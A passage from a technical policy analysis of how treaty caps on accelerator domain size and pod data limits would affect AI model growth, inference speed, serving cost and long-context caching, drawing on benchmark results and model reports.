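If memory per package keeps growing by 38 per cent a year, a cap on packages gets tighter only when models grow faster than that. Estimates of model growth fall on both sides of this rate. The consultancy Omdia calculates that leading models have grown only about 5 per cent a year since 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026). But Omdia starts counting just after a two-year jump of more than a hundredfold, which makes the later growth look slow. Growth was about 45 per cent a year from GPT-4 to Fable, using Lucid's estimate for Fable, about 90 per cent a year for DeepSeek's flagship between V3 and V4-Pro, and around 150 per cent a year from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3.

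The following table starts from a model with 6 trillion parameters at the end of 2026, at four bits per weight. It shows how long its successors would take to outgrow half the memory of 72 packages:

| Growth in parameters per year | If memory per package grows 38% a year | If it stays at Rubin's level |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never | 25 years |
| 45% | 25 years | 3.3 years |
| 90% | 3.9 years | 1.9 years |
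| 150% | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |

At the fastest rate, a cap of 72 packages would begin to bind around the start of 2029, and at DeepSeek's rate in late 2030. The 25-year figure in the second row is sensitive to small changes in either growth rate, because the two rates are so close. If memory grew by only 24 per cent a year, as it did between the GB200 and Rubin racks, the figure would fall to eight years.

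The two fastest rates probably overstate future growth at the frontier, because they come from Chinese companies that started with models well below GPT-4's reported size and have since caught up with it. Mistral's latest step works out at roughly 50 per cent a year. The 45 per cent rate, however, relies on estimates of both the starting and final model sizes, and if Fable is much larger than Lucid thinks, the leading companies' models have been growing faster. On most of these assumptions, models would not outgrow a cap of 72 packages for some years. OpenAI has trained and served its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on Blackwell GPUs, whose standard racks link no more than 72.

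A cap of eight packages already constrains the largest models. Kimi K3 takes up more than half the memory of eight Rubin packages, and a 6-trillion-parameter model would need at least 11 packages for its weights alone. A model of V4-Pro's size that grew at DeepSeek's rate would exceed half the memory of eight packages in a little over a year, while one of Mistral Large 4's size that grew at Mistral's rate would take at least seven years. Operators of mid-sized models could therefore tolerate an eight-package cap for much longer than the leading companies could.

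If a model no longer fits in one group of chips under a size limit, an operator can use pipeline parallelism between two groups, as Meta did with Llama. This hardly works under a boundary limit, because each token's running state would have to cross from one pod to the next. In Kimi K3, that state is 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at two bytes each. At Lucid's limit of 125 megabytes per second, fewer than 9,000 tokens could cross each second, less than Sarbakysh and Moskvin allow for a single GPU. A pod under a boundary limit therefore has to hold the entire model.

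Models would outgrow a cap of 13.5 terabytes sooner than a cap of 72 packages. Successors to the 6-trillion-parameter model would outgrow half of that memory in about two years at 45 per cent annual growth, and in less than one year at 150 per cent.

A treaty that restricts training would also slow the growth of models, though less so if it limits only the number of operations. The operations in a training run depend on the parameters used for each token, and a developer can add experts without using more of them for each token. DeepSeek's flagship went from 37 billion parameters per token to 49 billion, an increase of a third, while its total size more than doubled. Developers could therefore stay under a limit on operations and keep building models that need more memory to serve. Negotiators who wanted to keep a pod size fixed for many years would also have to limit the total number of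 parameters.

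## How much speed and cost a larger domain buys

A model that fits inside a capped group of chips may still answer more slowly there than in a larger group, because fewer chips take longer to read the weights for each token. Leaving out KV caches and adding a fixed delay for the exchanges between chips gives a lower bound:

time per token = size of the weights ÷ (chips × memory bandwidth per chip) + delay

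Suppose the delay is 1 millisecond. The chips that run DeepSeek-R1 exchange data about 120 times per token, so this allows a little over 8 microseconds for each exchange. Blackwell GPUs read their memory at 8 terabytes per second. With 1 terabyte of weights, 72 of them need 1.7 milliseconds for reading and 1 for the delay, so a user gets at most 365 tokens per second. The table compares this with a domain of 576:

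| Weights | Memory bandwidth per chip | 72 chips | 576 chips | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 8 TB/s (Blackwell) | 365 tokens/s | 822 tokens/s | 2.2 times |
| 6 TB | 8 TB/s | 88 tokens/s | 434 tokens/s | 5.0 times |
| 1 TB | 19.2 TB/s (Rubin) | 580 tokens/s | 917 tokens/s | 1.6 times |
| 6 TB | 19.2 TB/s | 187 tokens/s | 648 tokens/s | 3.5 times |

Eight times as many chips never make the model eight times as fast, because the delay remains. Faster memory also reduces the gain. For the 6-terabyte model, the gain falls from 5 times to 3.5, or to 3.2 at the 22 terabytes per second that NVIDIA gave for Rubin in an earlier technical post. If models stayed the same size, a cap of 72 chips would therefore limit speed less with each generation of memory. If the weights grew as fast as memory bandwidth, the gain would stay the same.

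The result depends heavily on the delay. These are the gains from 72 to 576 chips with other values:

| Delay | 1 TB, Blackwell | 6 TB, Blackwell | 6 TB, Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 ms | 4.3 times | 6.9 times | 5.8 times |
| 1 ms | 2.2 times | 5.0 times | 3.5 times |
| 2 ms | 1.7 times | 3.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 5 ms | 1.3 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |

Delays of several milliseconds do occur. When Google's engineers adapted DeepSeek-V3 to TPUs, they combined two exchanges in each layer into one and saved about 80 microseconds per layer. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) calculate in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* that this saves 4.64 milliseconds per token over the model's 58 expert layers. The saving alone is more than four times the delay assumed above.

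A larger domain may also have a longer delay, since a 576-GPU system needs a second layer of switches. If the delay were 1 millisecond with 72 chips and 2 milliseconds with 576, the gain for the 6-terabyte model on Blackwell would fall from 5 times to 3.5 times. For the 1-terabyte model, the gain would be only 1.2 times.

### Speed for one user and cost per token

These figures are for the speed one user sees. If an operator moves the 6-terabyte model from 72 to 576 Blackwell chips without adding users, it pays for eight times as many chips but gets five times as many tokens, so each token costs about 60 per cent more. For the 1-terabyte model, the cost per token rises more than threefold.

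Each token could also cost a fifth as much if the operator has eight times as many users, because each chip then serves as many people as before, but five times as fast. This is the most favourable case, because it ignores the time spent reading the KV caches and doing the arithmetic. That time is the same as in the smaller group if each chip has the same number of users. In a very large batch it takes up most of each step, so reading the weights faster saves little.

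The formula also assumes that the chips read all the weights at every step. That is nearly true when a mixture-of-experts model runs a large batch, but each token for a single user needs only a few experts. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the example of GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. At four bits per weight, the chips read only about 21 gigabytes for each of those tokens. Eight B200 GPUs can do that in a third of a millisecond, which would allow 3,047 tokens per second. Spreading the work over 72 GPUs would save at most 0.3 milliseconds per token.

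No GPU system comes close to that speed. Ordinary serving software runs each decode step as a long series of small programs, and starting and coordinating them takes time regardless of the number of chips. A specialised program, TileRT, avoids much of this delay by compiling the whole step into one program that runs continuously. On eight B200s with eight-bit weights, it reached 494 tokens per second. With longer prompts of about 8,000 tokens it reached 340, while the fastest earlier result, from a 72-GPU GB300 rack, was 181. TileRT's tokens are expensive because it serves only one request at a time. Its results show that single-user speed on current hardware depends more on fixed delays than on domain size. SemiAnalysis adds that memory bandwidth has grown two- or threefold with each GPU generation, while memory latency, the wait before data start to arrive, has not improved.

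A larger domain should matter most at moderate speeds. At low speeds, batches are so large that caches and arithmetic take up most of the time, and at very high speeds, fixed delays take up most of it.

### DeepSeek's estimate

The best-known calculation in favour of large domains comes from DeepSeek. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, ask how fast the company's model could run if the exchange between experts were the only limit. For InfiniBand at 400 gigabits per second, or 50 gigabytes, they calculate the time for sending tokens to the experts and returning the results:

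(1 + 2 bytes) × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers per token ÷ 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

The chips send each number to the experts in one byte and return it in two. They also split the batch in half, so that one half communicates while the other computes. Each layer therefore takes 242 microseconds and all 61 layers take 14.76 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. The links of a GB200 NVL72 carry 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, which cuts the time for the same traffic to 0.82 milliseconds and raises the limit to about 1,200 tokens per second.

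The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- Each chip holds one expert and handles about 32 tokens at a time.
- Every token goes to eight chosen experts and one that all tokens share.
- The links run at their full rate, with no fixed delay.
- Computation takes no longer than the communication it overlaps with.
- Contexts are short enough for attention to take little time.

Zhao and colleagues call the higher figure purely theoretical and say nobody has validated it. The 18-fold gain is the ratio of the two link speeds, 900 to 50. Adding a delay of 1 millisecond to both cases would reduce the speeds to 63 and about 550 tokens per second, and the gain to less than ninefold.

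The numbers also don't quite apply to a 72-GPU rack. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each expert layer, so a system with one expert per chip would need at least 256 chips. In a GB200 rack, each GPU would have to hold three or four experts from each layer. At one byte per weight, the rack needs about 1.2 milliseconds just to read the model's 671 gigabytes, which is longer than the 0.82 milliseconds that DeepSeek allows for the whole token.

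The lower figure is too pessimistic for an eight-GPU cap. It assumes that all expert traffic crosses the slow network. But at four bits per weight the model needs about 340 gigabytes and one B200 server has 1.4 terabytes of memory, so an operator can keep all expert traffic inside the server.

### Eight GPUs against 72 with nearly the same chip

*GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares eight-GPU B200 servers with the GB200 NVL72 rack, using a May 2026 run of InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. Both systems used four-bit weights, the same serving software and separate GPUs for prefill and decode, with about 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The costs below are per million tokens, counting both input and output. They assume that a large cloud company owns the hardware, at $1.95 per hour for a B200 and $2.21 for a GPU in the rack.

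| Tokens per second for each user | B200 servers | GB200 rack | Servers' cost ÷ rack's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $0.044 | $0.044 | 1.0 |
| 60 | $0.059 | $0.056 | 1.1 |
| 75 | $0.078 | $0.066 | 1.2 |
| 100 | $0.178 | $0.091 | 2.0 |
| 125 | $0.576 | $0.149 | 3.9 |
| 150 | $0.929 | $0.319 | 2.9 |
| 200 | $1.63 | $1.42 | 1.1 |
| 250 | $2.81 | $3.30 | 0.9 |

The rack has a large cost advantage at intermediate speeds, but not at low or high ones. At 25 tokens per second, an eight-GPU cap would have cost operators almost nothing. At 125, it would have nearly quadrupled the price. At 250, the servers were cheaper than the rack, and only they reached 300, although the rack came close with 286.

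The sizes of the expert groups explain most of this. In the cheapest and slowest configuration, both systems divided the experts among only four GPUs. In the fastest ones, both used eight, so the rack gained nothing from its additional links and still cost 13 per cent more per GPU. The rack used groups of 32 only in the configurations between these extremes. Each GPU then held a small share of the experts, so it spent less time reading weights and applied each weight it read to tokens from many other GPUs. A B200 server can form a group of that size only by sending expert traffic over Ethernet, at an eighteenth of the speed.

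In the configurations that SemiAnalysis lists for the rack, no expert group used more than 32 GPUs, and another 4 to 12 GPUs handled prefill. A cap of 32 packages would therefore have permitted every expert group in the test. For this model, the whole gain came from going from eight GPUs to 32.

The cap also looks worse when measured by price than by speed. At about $0.15 per million tokens, the rack gives a user 125 tokens per second, while interpolating between the servers' results gives about 95 at the same price. At other prices the rack is at most about a third faster. Cost rises so steeply with speed in this range that a customer who would accept slightly slower answers could avoid most of the cap's cost.

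### Newer models and newer chips

SemiAnalysis has since tested larger models. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs GB200 NVL72* uses recorded sessions of coding agents, in which the context grows with every turn and the system takes most of each request from its cache. Cached tokens cost very little to process, so prices per million tokens are far lower than in the R1 test. SemiAnalysis ran the same workload on the B300 and GB300, which have more memory per GPU. A third comparison, also by SemiAnalysis, covers Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter Kimi K2 family with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. These are the results from October 2026, with the eight-GPU servers' cost first and the rack's second:

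| Model and chips | Low speed | Middle speed | High speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, B200 and GB200 | $0.014 and $0.017 at 110 tokens/s | $0.066 and $0.039 at 169 | $0.122 and $0.122 at 227 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, B300 and GB300 | $0.029 and $0.007 at 90 | $0.091 and $0.032 at 155 | $0.166 and $0.112 at 220 |
| Kimi K2 family, B200 and GB200 | $0.128 and $0.058 at 64 | $0.301 and $0.334 at 103 | $0.772 and $0.705 at 141 |

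The first row follows the same pattern as R1, with a smaller gap. In the Kimi row, the rack costs less than half as much at the lowest speed shown, and the two systems are close at the other speeds.

The second row is weak evidence that the penalty for an eight-GPU cap grew from one chip generation to the next. The B300 servers cost four times as much as the rack at 90 tokens per second, but their results are suspiciously poor. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* reports 43,743 tokens per second per GPU for a B200 server at nearly the same speed, about twice the B300's figure, even though the B300 has more memory and faster arithmetic. Poorly tuned software is a more likely cause of the B300's poor results than the number of linked GPUs.

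The fair comparison for a cap is therefore between the GB300 rack and the cheaper B200 server. By the figures on that page, the server costs about 1.5 times as much as the rack at 90 tokens per second and about the same near 160 and 220. By the less favourable B200 figure in the table, the server would cost roughly twice as much at around 160.

Other results also favour eight-GPU servers at the extremes of speed. At 50 tokens per second on the agent sessions, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists B200 servers as the cheapest and the GB300 rack as 54 per cent more expensive. At 200 tokens per second with a fixed prompt length, V4-Pro costs $1.41 on B300 servers, $2.10 on the GB300 rack and $5.92 on the GB200 rack, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*.

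These prices can change sharply within weeks. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar*, a page from 21 September, lists a cost of $0.179 for the GB300 rack and $0.121 for the B300 servers at 151 tokens per second. By 9 October, the same rack cost $0.032 at 155 tokens per second, less than a fifth as much. SemiAnalysis also warns that its cost figures aren't strictly comparable when one system runs prefill and decode on separate chips and the other doesn't. Two or three such snapshots are too few for a negotiator to infer a trend.

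Software differences can even create an apparent advantage for the larger domain. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports that in spring 2026 the rack's peak throughput per GPU on that model was 3.13 times that of B200 servers. The rack reached this peak with a decode group of eight GPUs, which would fit in one server. It also separated prefill from decode, while the servers did not and used expert groups of four GPUs.

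For dense models, the evidence comes from MLPerf, an industry benchmark where manufacturers submit their own results. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut* reports that in the September 2025 round, the GB200 rack produced nearly 50 per cent more tokens per GPU than a B200 server on an interactive test with Llama 3.1 405B. Here too, the rack separated prefill from decode and the server did not, so the figure is an upper estimate of the larger domain's contribution.

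More memory per chip can help as much as more links. SemiAnalysis found that the GB300 rack delivers up to 2.83 times the throughput of the GB200 rack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to its summary on the Kimi page. At moderate speeds, the GB300 produces 2.31 times as many tokens per dollar. Both racks link 72 GPUs, but the GB300 has 50 per cent more memory, which allows an arrangement that doesn't fit on the GB200. A cap on the number of packages would not have prevented this gain.

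### Why comparisons with H100 servers overstate the gain

Vendors usually compare a new rack with H100 or H200 servers, which differ from it in chip, number format and software as well as domain size. For example, TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) repeats NVIDIA's claim that a GB300 rack delivers up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as the Hopper generation.

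A test by LMSYS, a research group that develops serving software, gives a rough idea of how much of the GB200 NVL72 rack's speedup comes from its number format. *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that the rack generates 13,386 tokens per second per GPU in decode, 4.8 times as many as H100s. That result uses four-bit experts, which the H100's arithmetic units do not support. With the older number formats, the rack generates 9,087, about 3.3 times as many as the H100s.

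The GB200 also has 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth. If decode speeds up in proportion to bandwidth, a factor of about 1.4 remains to be explained by the larger domain, the GB200's memory capacity, which is more than twice the H100's, and any improvement in software. The software's contribution may be considerable, because three months earlier LMSYS had measured only 7,583 tokens per second on the same type of rack, 2.7 times the H100's figure.

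This breakdown applies to one operating point with 2,000-token prompts. At a speed where H100 servers can barely serve the model, the total gain would be much larger, and the domain's contribution might be too. But attributing all of the 4.8 to the step from eight linked GPUs to 72 would greatly exaggerate the effect of an eight-GPU cap.

### Beyond 72 chips

Most evidence for domains larger than 72 GPUs comes from performance models. The most detailed is *Scaling Intelligence*, which simulates training on 8,192 GPUs in domains of 8 to 1,024. It uses two mixture-of-experts models, one with 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts per layer, the other with 29 trillion parameters and 128 experts per layer. When the scale-out network carries 100 gigabytes per second per GPU, the gains from larger domains level off at 64 GPUs for the smaller model and 512 for the larger one, which is four GPUs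 per expert in both cases.

Current models have more and much smaller experts, so one GPU can hold several of them. That is how DeepSeek-R1, with 256 experts per layer, could run on groups of 32 or fewer GPUs. The domain size at which the gains level off depends on how a developer divides the model as well as on its total size, so negotiators would need more than a parameter count to decide where to set the cap.

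The study also simulates a network with no cap, which connects all 65,536 GPUs of a data centre at scale-up speed. For the larger model, training throughput is about 30 per cent higher than with 64-GPU domains and a scale-out network of 200 gigabytes per second. For the smaller model, the two networks perform about equally up to roughly 4,000 GPUs, and the 30 per cent gap appears only beyond that.

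More memory per GPU can also offset much of the disadvantage of a restricted network. In a simulation with 512 GPUs, adding memory reduces the unrestricted network's advantage from 30 per cent to 2 per cent for the smaller model, because the system no longer has to split the model into as many pieces. For the larger model, the advantage falls to 12 per cent.

These results are only a rough guide to inference, where delays matter more than in training. The study also measures total throughput, but the decode formula shows that a larger domain could give each user faster answers without raising throughput. Still, the results suggest when a cap of 72 might begin to reduce throughput noticeably. If models grew by 45 per cent a year from 6 trillion parameters, they would reach 29 trillion in a little over four years.

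Google's pods could provide measurements at this scale, since they already link thousands of chips. Ibarra and colleagues expect domains of more than 1,000 TPUs to allow very wide expert parallelism that a 72-GPU rack can't match. In September 2026, they published the first independent results for Google's Ironwood TPU, using a 397-billion-parameter model. At 100 tokens per second, Ironwood cost $0.181 per million tokens, against $0.222 for B200 servers and $0.276 for B300 servers, all with eight-bit weights.

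SemiAnalysis notes in its glossary that those tests ran on small slices of a pod, so they provide little evidence about large domains. Ironwood produced fewer tokens per chip than the GPUs across most of the speed range, and its advantage came from a lower hourly price. It was also compared with a 72-GPU GB300 rack that ran prefill and decode on separate chips, which Google's public software could not yet do well. Ironwood was competitive at the fastest and slowest response times, but the rack delivered about 30 per cent more for the money in between. SemiAnalysis has promised results for larger TPU configurations in a later article.

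## What longer contexts add

SemiAnalysis used prompts of about 1,000 tokens when it compared eight-GPU servers with the 72-GPU rack on DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's newest models accept a million. An agent that works on a large program for hours can fill much of that context with source code, test results and its own earlier output. Every token adds to the KV cache, which the chips have to store and read again at each step.

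### Memory for every user

The size of the cache depends on the model's design. In each of its 126 layers, Llama 3.1 405B stores eight pairs of vectors per token. Each pair consists of a key, which later tokens use to find relevant text, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. Each vector has 128 numbers, so at two bytes per number the cache comes to:

126 layers × 8 pairs × 2 vectors × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes per token

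Zhao and colleagues give the same figure for Llama, and 70,272 bytes for their own DeepSeek-V3. The difference comes from latent attention, which compresses each layer's keys and values into one short vector and stores only that. The V3 figure works out to 576 numbers per layer over 61 layers, compared with 2,048 per layer for Llama.

A session of a million tokens therefore takes up 70 gigabytes with V3 and 516 with Llama. A hundred such sessions take up 7 and 52 terabytes respectively. V3's weights need only 0.67 terabytes at eight bits, far less than the caches for its hundred sessions. A Rubin rack could easily hold all hundred V3 sessions, but fewer than 40 of the Llama sessions.

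This affects a size limit less than one might expect. The table shows how many million-token sessions fit if a group holds one copy of V3 and uses the rest of its memory for caches:

| Rubin GPUs in the group | Memory | Sessions | Sessions per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.3 TB | 23 | 2.9 |
| 72 | 20.7 TB | 285 | 4.0 |
| 576 | 166 TB | about 2,350 | 4.1 |

The eight-GPU group supports fewer sessions per GPU because its copy of the weights fills more than a quarter of its memory. Going from eight GPUs to 72 gives an operator 38 per cent more sessions per GPU, and going from 72 to 576 adds only about 3 per cent. For a model with 6 terabytes of weights, the step from 72 to 576 would add 36 per cent.

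These ratios are the same for any context length. If every session grew to two million tokens, each group would hold half as many sessions, and serving a user would take twice as much memory with or without the cap. A cap becomes more of a burden only when a group has space for very few sessions. For example, eight Rubin GPUs can hold Llama and three million-token sessions, but the remaining memory, about 350 gigabytes, is too small for a fourth.

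### Reading one cache with many chips

Chips read the weights once per step for the whole batch, but each cache is used for only one user, so a larger batch doesn't spread the time spent reading it across more users. More chips don't necessarily help either. When DeepSeek serves R1, for example, each GPU handles attention for its own users and keeps their caches. In this setup, a Blackwell GPU needs 8.8 milliseconds to read a 70-gigabyte cache, which limits that user to about 114 tokens per second regardless of how many other GPUs are in the domain.

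Tensor parallelism can divide a cache by its key-value heads, but Llama has only eight per layer. With more than eight GPUs, some have to store copies of the same heads, and reading the cache gets no faster. Latent attention makes this worse because its attention heads all share one compressed vector, so even a second GPU would need a full copy of the cache.

*Helix Parallelism* (Bhatia, More and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this for NVIDIA's large domains by dividing the cache by position in the text. If eight GPUs share a million-token session, each stores about 125,000 tokens. For every new token, each GPU computes attention over its own slice, producing a partial result and a number that determines how much the slice should count. The GPUs exchange these once, then rescale and add the partial results to get exactly what a single GPU would have computed. The same GPUs then divide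 the weights for the rest of the layer among themselves. An earlier method, Medha, also sliced the cache but ran the rest of each layer on a fixed group of about eight GPUs.

The amount of data in the exchange doesn't depend on the length of the context, so the method suits very long ones. The reading time for one layer is:

time = users × 2 × pairs per GPU × numbers per vector × (context length ÷ slices) × bytes per number ÷ memory bandwidth per GPU

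The following figures are for eight users of Llama 3.1 405B, each with a million tokens of context, on Blackwell GPUs. Weights and caches use four bits per number. The speeds are upper limits because they exclude time spent on arithmetic and communication between GPUs.

| Arrangement | Reading caches | Reading weights | Speed for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs, one pair each | 16.1 ms | 3.2 ms | 52 tokens/s |
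| 64 GPUs, divided only by pairs | 16.1 ms | 0.4 ms | 60 tokens/s |
| 64 GPUs, eight pairs and eight slices | 2.0 ms | 0.4 ms | 415 tokens/s |

With slicing, the group of 64 is eight times as fast as the group of eight and uses eight times as many GPUs, so the cost per token is the same. An operator capped at eight GPUs could go faster by serving one user at a time, but would reach only about 190 tokens per second, at more than twice the cost per token. For a model with a cache as large as Llama's, long contexts therefore make a small cap considerably more expensive for customers who want fast answers.

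Bhatia and colleagues at NVIDIA tested Helix only in the company's own simulator. They simulated more than 100,000 configurations of 1 to 64 GPUs in a GB200 rack, all with million-token contexts and four-bit numbers. For DeepSeek-R1, Helix raised the speed one user sees by a factor of up to 1.5, or allowed up to 32 times as many users at the same speed. For Llama, the highest speed rose by 13 per cent, and throughput was up to four times that of tensor parallelism.

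The baseline was the best of the existing methods on the same rack, and it could also use all 64 GPUs. The gains therefore come from dividing the work better and don't measure the advantage of 64 linked GPUs over eight. The 32-fold figure is a maximum, reached at a particular speed. Bhatia and colleagues published results only relative to the baseline. They also note that neither model was built for contexts of a million tokens.

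### Models that store less and read less

Developers have meanwhile reduced the cache itself, by much more than Helix speeds up reading. One approach is sparse attention, in which a small component called an indexer scores the stored tokens and the model reads only the highest-scoring ones. On its own, sparse attention saves reading time but no memory, since any stored token might be relevant later.

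*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 models, describes a design that reduces both cache size and computation. Some layers merge the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, and the indexer chooses among the merged entries. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and read all the entries. Every layer also keeps the most recent tokens unmerged, because nearby text tends to matter most. DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 10 per cent as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, and 27 per cent as much computation per token. For the smaller V4-Flash, its estimates are 7 and 10 per cent.

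V4.1-Flash, a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network, goes further. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its cache takes up 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's. The model has 40 layers, but only four of them create long-range cache entries, which most of the others reuse. Three of these four merge tokens in pairs, so together the four layers store two and a half entries per token. An entry needs 288 bytes for its content, at about four bits per number, and 68 bytes for the indexer:

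(3 × ½ + 1) × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

A million-token session then fits in 0.89 gigabytes, and a hundred of them take up about half the memory of one B200. This leaves out the recent tokens that each layer keeps separately, which don't grow with context length. For each new token, the chips scan the indexer's part of the cache and read up to 512 entries per layer, about 0.2 gigabytes in total, compared with 70 for V3. One Blackwell GPU can read that in a few hundredths of a millisecond, so splitting the cache across a large domain would save almost no time.

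Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary that the model updates with every token. Developers usually combine it with some ordinary attention layers, whose caches still grow. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured an internal Moonshot model with a trillion parameters and three linear layers for every ordinary one. A prompt of 128,000 tokens produced a cache of 2.4 gigabytes. At the rate the cache grew between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, a million tokens would need about 17 gigabytes. The paper also estimates that Ring-2.5-1T, an open model with seven linear layers for every latent-attention layer, needs about a thirty-sixth of the cache of a conventional design.

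These figures come from the developers. Outsiders can check the size of a cache from the model's published design, but it is harder to check that the model loses no quality. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash despite its smaller cache, but V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice as many parameters and newer training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression. Not all developers have adopted these designs. MiniMax-M2.5, which the researchers used as an example of conventional attention, produces cache about 13 times as fast as a comparable model that limits most of its layers to recent tokens. The leading American companies don't publish such details.

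Still, DeepSeek cut its cache per token 79-fold in the 21 months between V3 and V4.1-Flash. A session would need as much memory as before only if its context had also grown 79-fold. The savings can't continue at this pace, because V4.1-Flash already uses four-bit numbers and shares its cache among most of its layers. If contexts keep growing after developers run out of ways to shrink the cache, the memory each session needs will grow in proportion.

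### Caches at the pod's edge

A boundary limit affects long contexts in a different way. If prefill and decode run in different pods, the cache has to pass through the limited connection between them. Under the limit of 1 gigabit per second that Lucid Computing worked out from a rack's prompts and answers, one million-token session would take this long to transfer:

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens | Transfer time |
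|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 516 GB | 69 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 70 GB | 9.4 minutes |
| Moonshot's internal model | about 17 KB | about 17 GB | 2.3 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 5 KB | about 5 GB | 41 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.89 GB | 7 seconds |

The V4-Pro figure is approximate. It follows from the ratios that DeepSeek gives between V4.1-Flash, V4-Flash and V4-Pro.

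Seven seconds might be tolerable for one user, but the transfer would occupy the pod's whole connection during that time. Whether a pod produces cache faster than the limit lets it send is more important. The researchers from Moonshot and Tsinghua measured the production rate on servers with eight H200s. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, MiniMax-M2.5 produced 60 gigabits per second, and the four open models with linear or other short-range layers produced between 2.6 and 8.3. At 128,000 tokens, the lowest rate was 1.5 gigabits per second, because prefill slows down on long prompts while the cache per token stays about the same. All these rates exceed Lucid's limit, even though each server has only a ninth as many GPUs as Lucid's pod.

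A busy rack would exceed the limit even with the smallest cache. Lucid's example rack can read 450,000 tokens per second. At 890 bytes per token, it would produce 3.2 gigabits of cache per second, more than three times the limit. With a cache like V3's, it would produce about 250 times the limit. Prefill and decode therefore have to share a pod.

This is a modest restriction in a 72-GPU rack. In SemiAnalysis's test with R1, the prefill and decode groups fitted into one rack with space left over. But the operator can no longer use cheaper or more suitable chips elsewhere for prefill.

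*Prefill-as-a-Service* estimates the benefit of that option. In its setup, 32 H200s process long prompts and send the caches over Ethernet to 64 H20s in another cluster. Only requests with more than about 19,400 new tokens go to the H200s. The researchers calculated from measured speeds that throughput would be 54 per cent higher than with 96 H20s, but only about 15 per cent higher at equal cost. They didn't run the whole system under load. Sending the caches would take an average of 13 gigabits per second, so a boundary limit would rule out the arrangement unless both kinds of chip were in one pod.

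Stored caches have to stay inside the pod too. When a user returns to a conversation, the operator can load the old cache instead of processing the whole text again. DeepSeek keeps these caches for at least 72 hours, on solid-state drives or in the memory of ordinary processors. Lucid's example pod has 4 terabytes of fast storage, enough for about 57 sessions of a million tokens with V3 and about 4,500 with V4.1-Flash. More storage would also help with prohibited training. NVIDIA's separate storage rack for caches would be of little use to such a pod unless the treaty counted the rack as part of the pod.

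### Starting again at every turn

Lucid's random router makes most stored caches useless. Each of an agent's tool results is a new request, and in a set of 100 pods the router has a one in 100 chance of sending it to the pod with the right cache. Any other pod has to read the entire conversation again.

Suppose an agent works for 50 turns and each turn adds 4,000 tokens. If the cache is available, the pod reads only the new tokens each time, or 200,000 in total. With random routing, it reads 4,000 tokens in the first turn, 8,000 in the second and 200,000 in the last:

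4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 5.1 million tokens

Without a cache, the session would need 25.5 times as much prefill. This would take Lucid's rack about 11 seconds at full capacity instead of less than half a second. At the $2.21 per GPU-hour that SemiAnalysis assumes for a GB200 rack, prefill would cost about 50 cents instead of 2. If the agent also wrote 500 tokens per turn, decode would take another quarter of a second at Lucid's rates, so the whole session would cost about 17 times as much as with a cache. The real increase could be larger, because Lucid's estimate of prefill speed leaves out the extra attention work in long contexts.

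For *n* turns of equal length, prefill grows by a factor of (*n* + 1) ÷ 2. An agent that filled a million-token context in steps of 4,000 would take 250 turns, and the pods would process about 125 million tokens instead of one million. If agents take on longer tasks each year, prefill will grow each year too, even if the hardware and the data limit stay the same, and a larger pod doesn't prevent this.

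Lucid Computing accounts for the repeated text when it calculates the data limit, and the limit is high enough to allow for it. All 5.1 million tokens come to about 20 megabytes, which takes a sixth of a second to send. Lucid concludes that the cap "should be operationally invisible to a compliant operator". That may be true of the cap itself, but Lucid acknowledges in a footnote that random routing will probably affect performance, especially under heavy load, and calls for more research.

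### Avoiding the repeated work

Lucid suggests letting an overloaded pod signal the router to send it no new requests for, say, ten seconds. This would spread the load more evenly, but the next turn of a conversation would still go to a pod that doesn't hold that conversation's cache.

Keeping a conversation on the same pod for several turns would reduce prefill, but random routing would then hardly slow an operator who wanted to train a prohibited model. If the router chose a new pod only every ten turns, the 50-turn session would need 600,000 tokens of prefill, which is three times the minimum instead of 25.5 times. However, the operator could open many conversations with tiny requests, learn from the replies which pods they had reached, and then send the training data only through the conversations on useful pods.

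If an operator instead defeated the router by putting pods with the same part of the model behind one router, Lucid calculates that the data limit alone would make training 90 to 220 times as slow, or perhaps only 25 times with strong compression, rather than at least 350 times. Negotiators would have to decide whether the lower figures gave enough protection.

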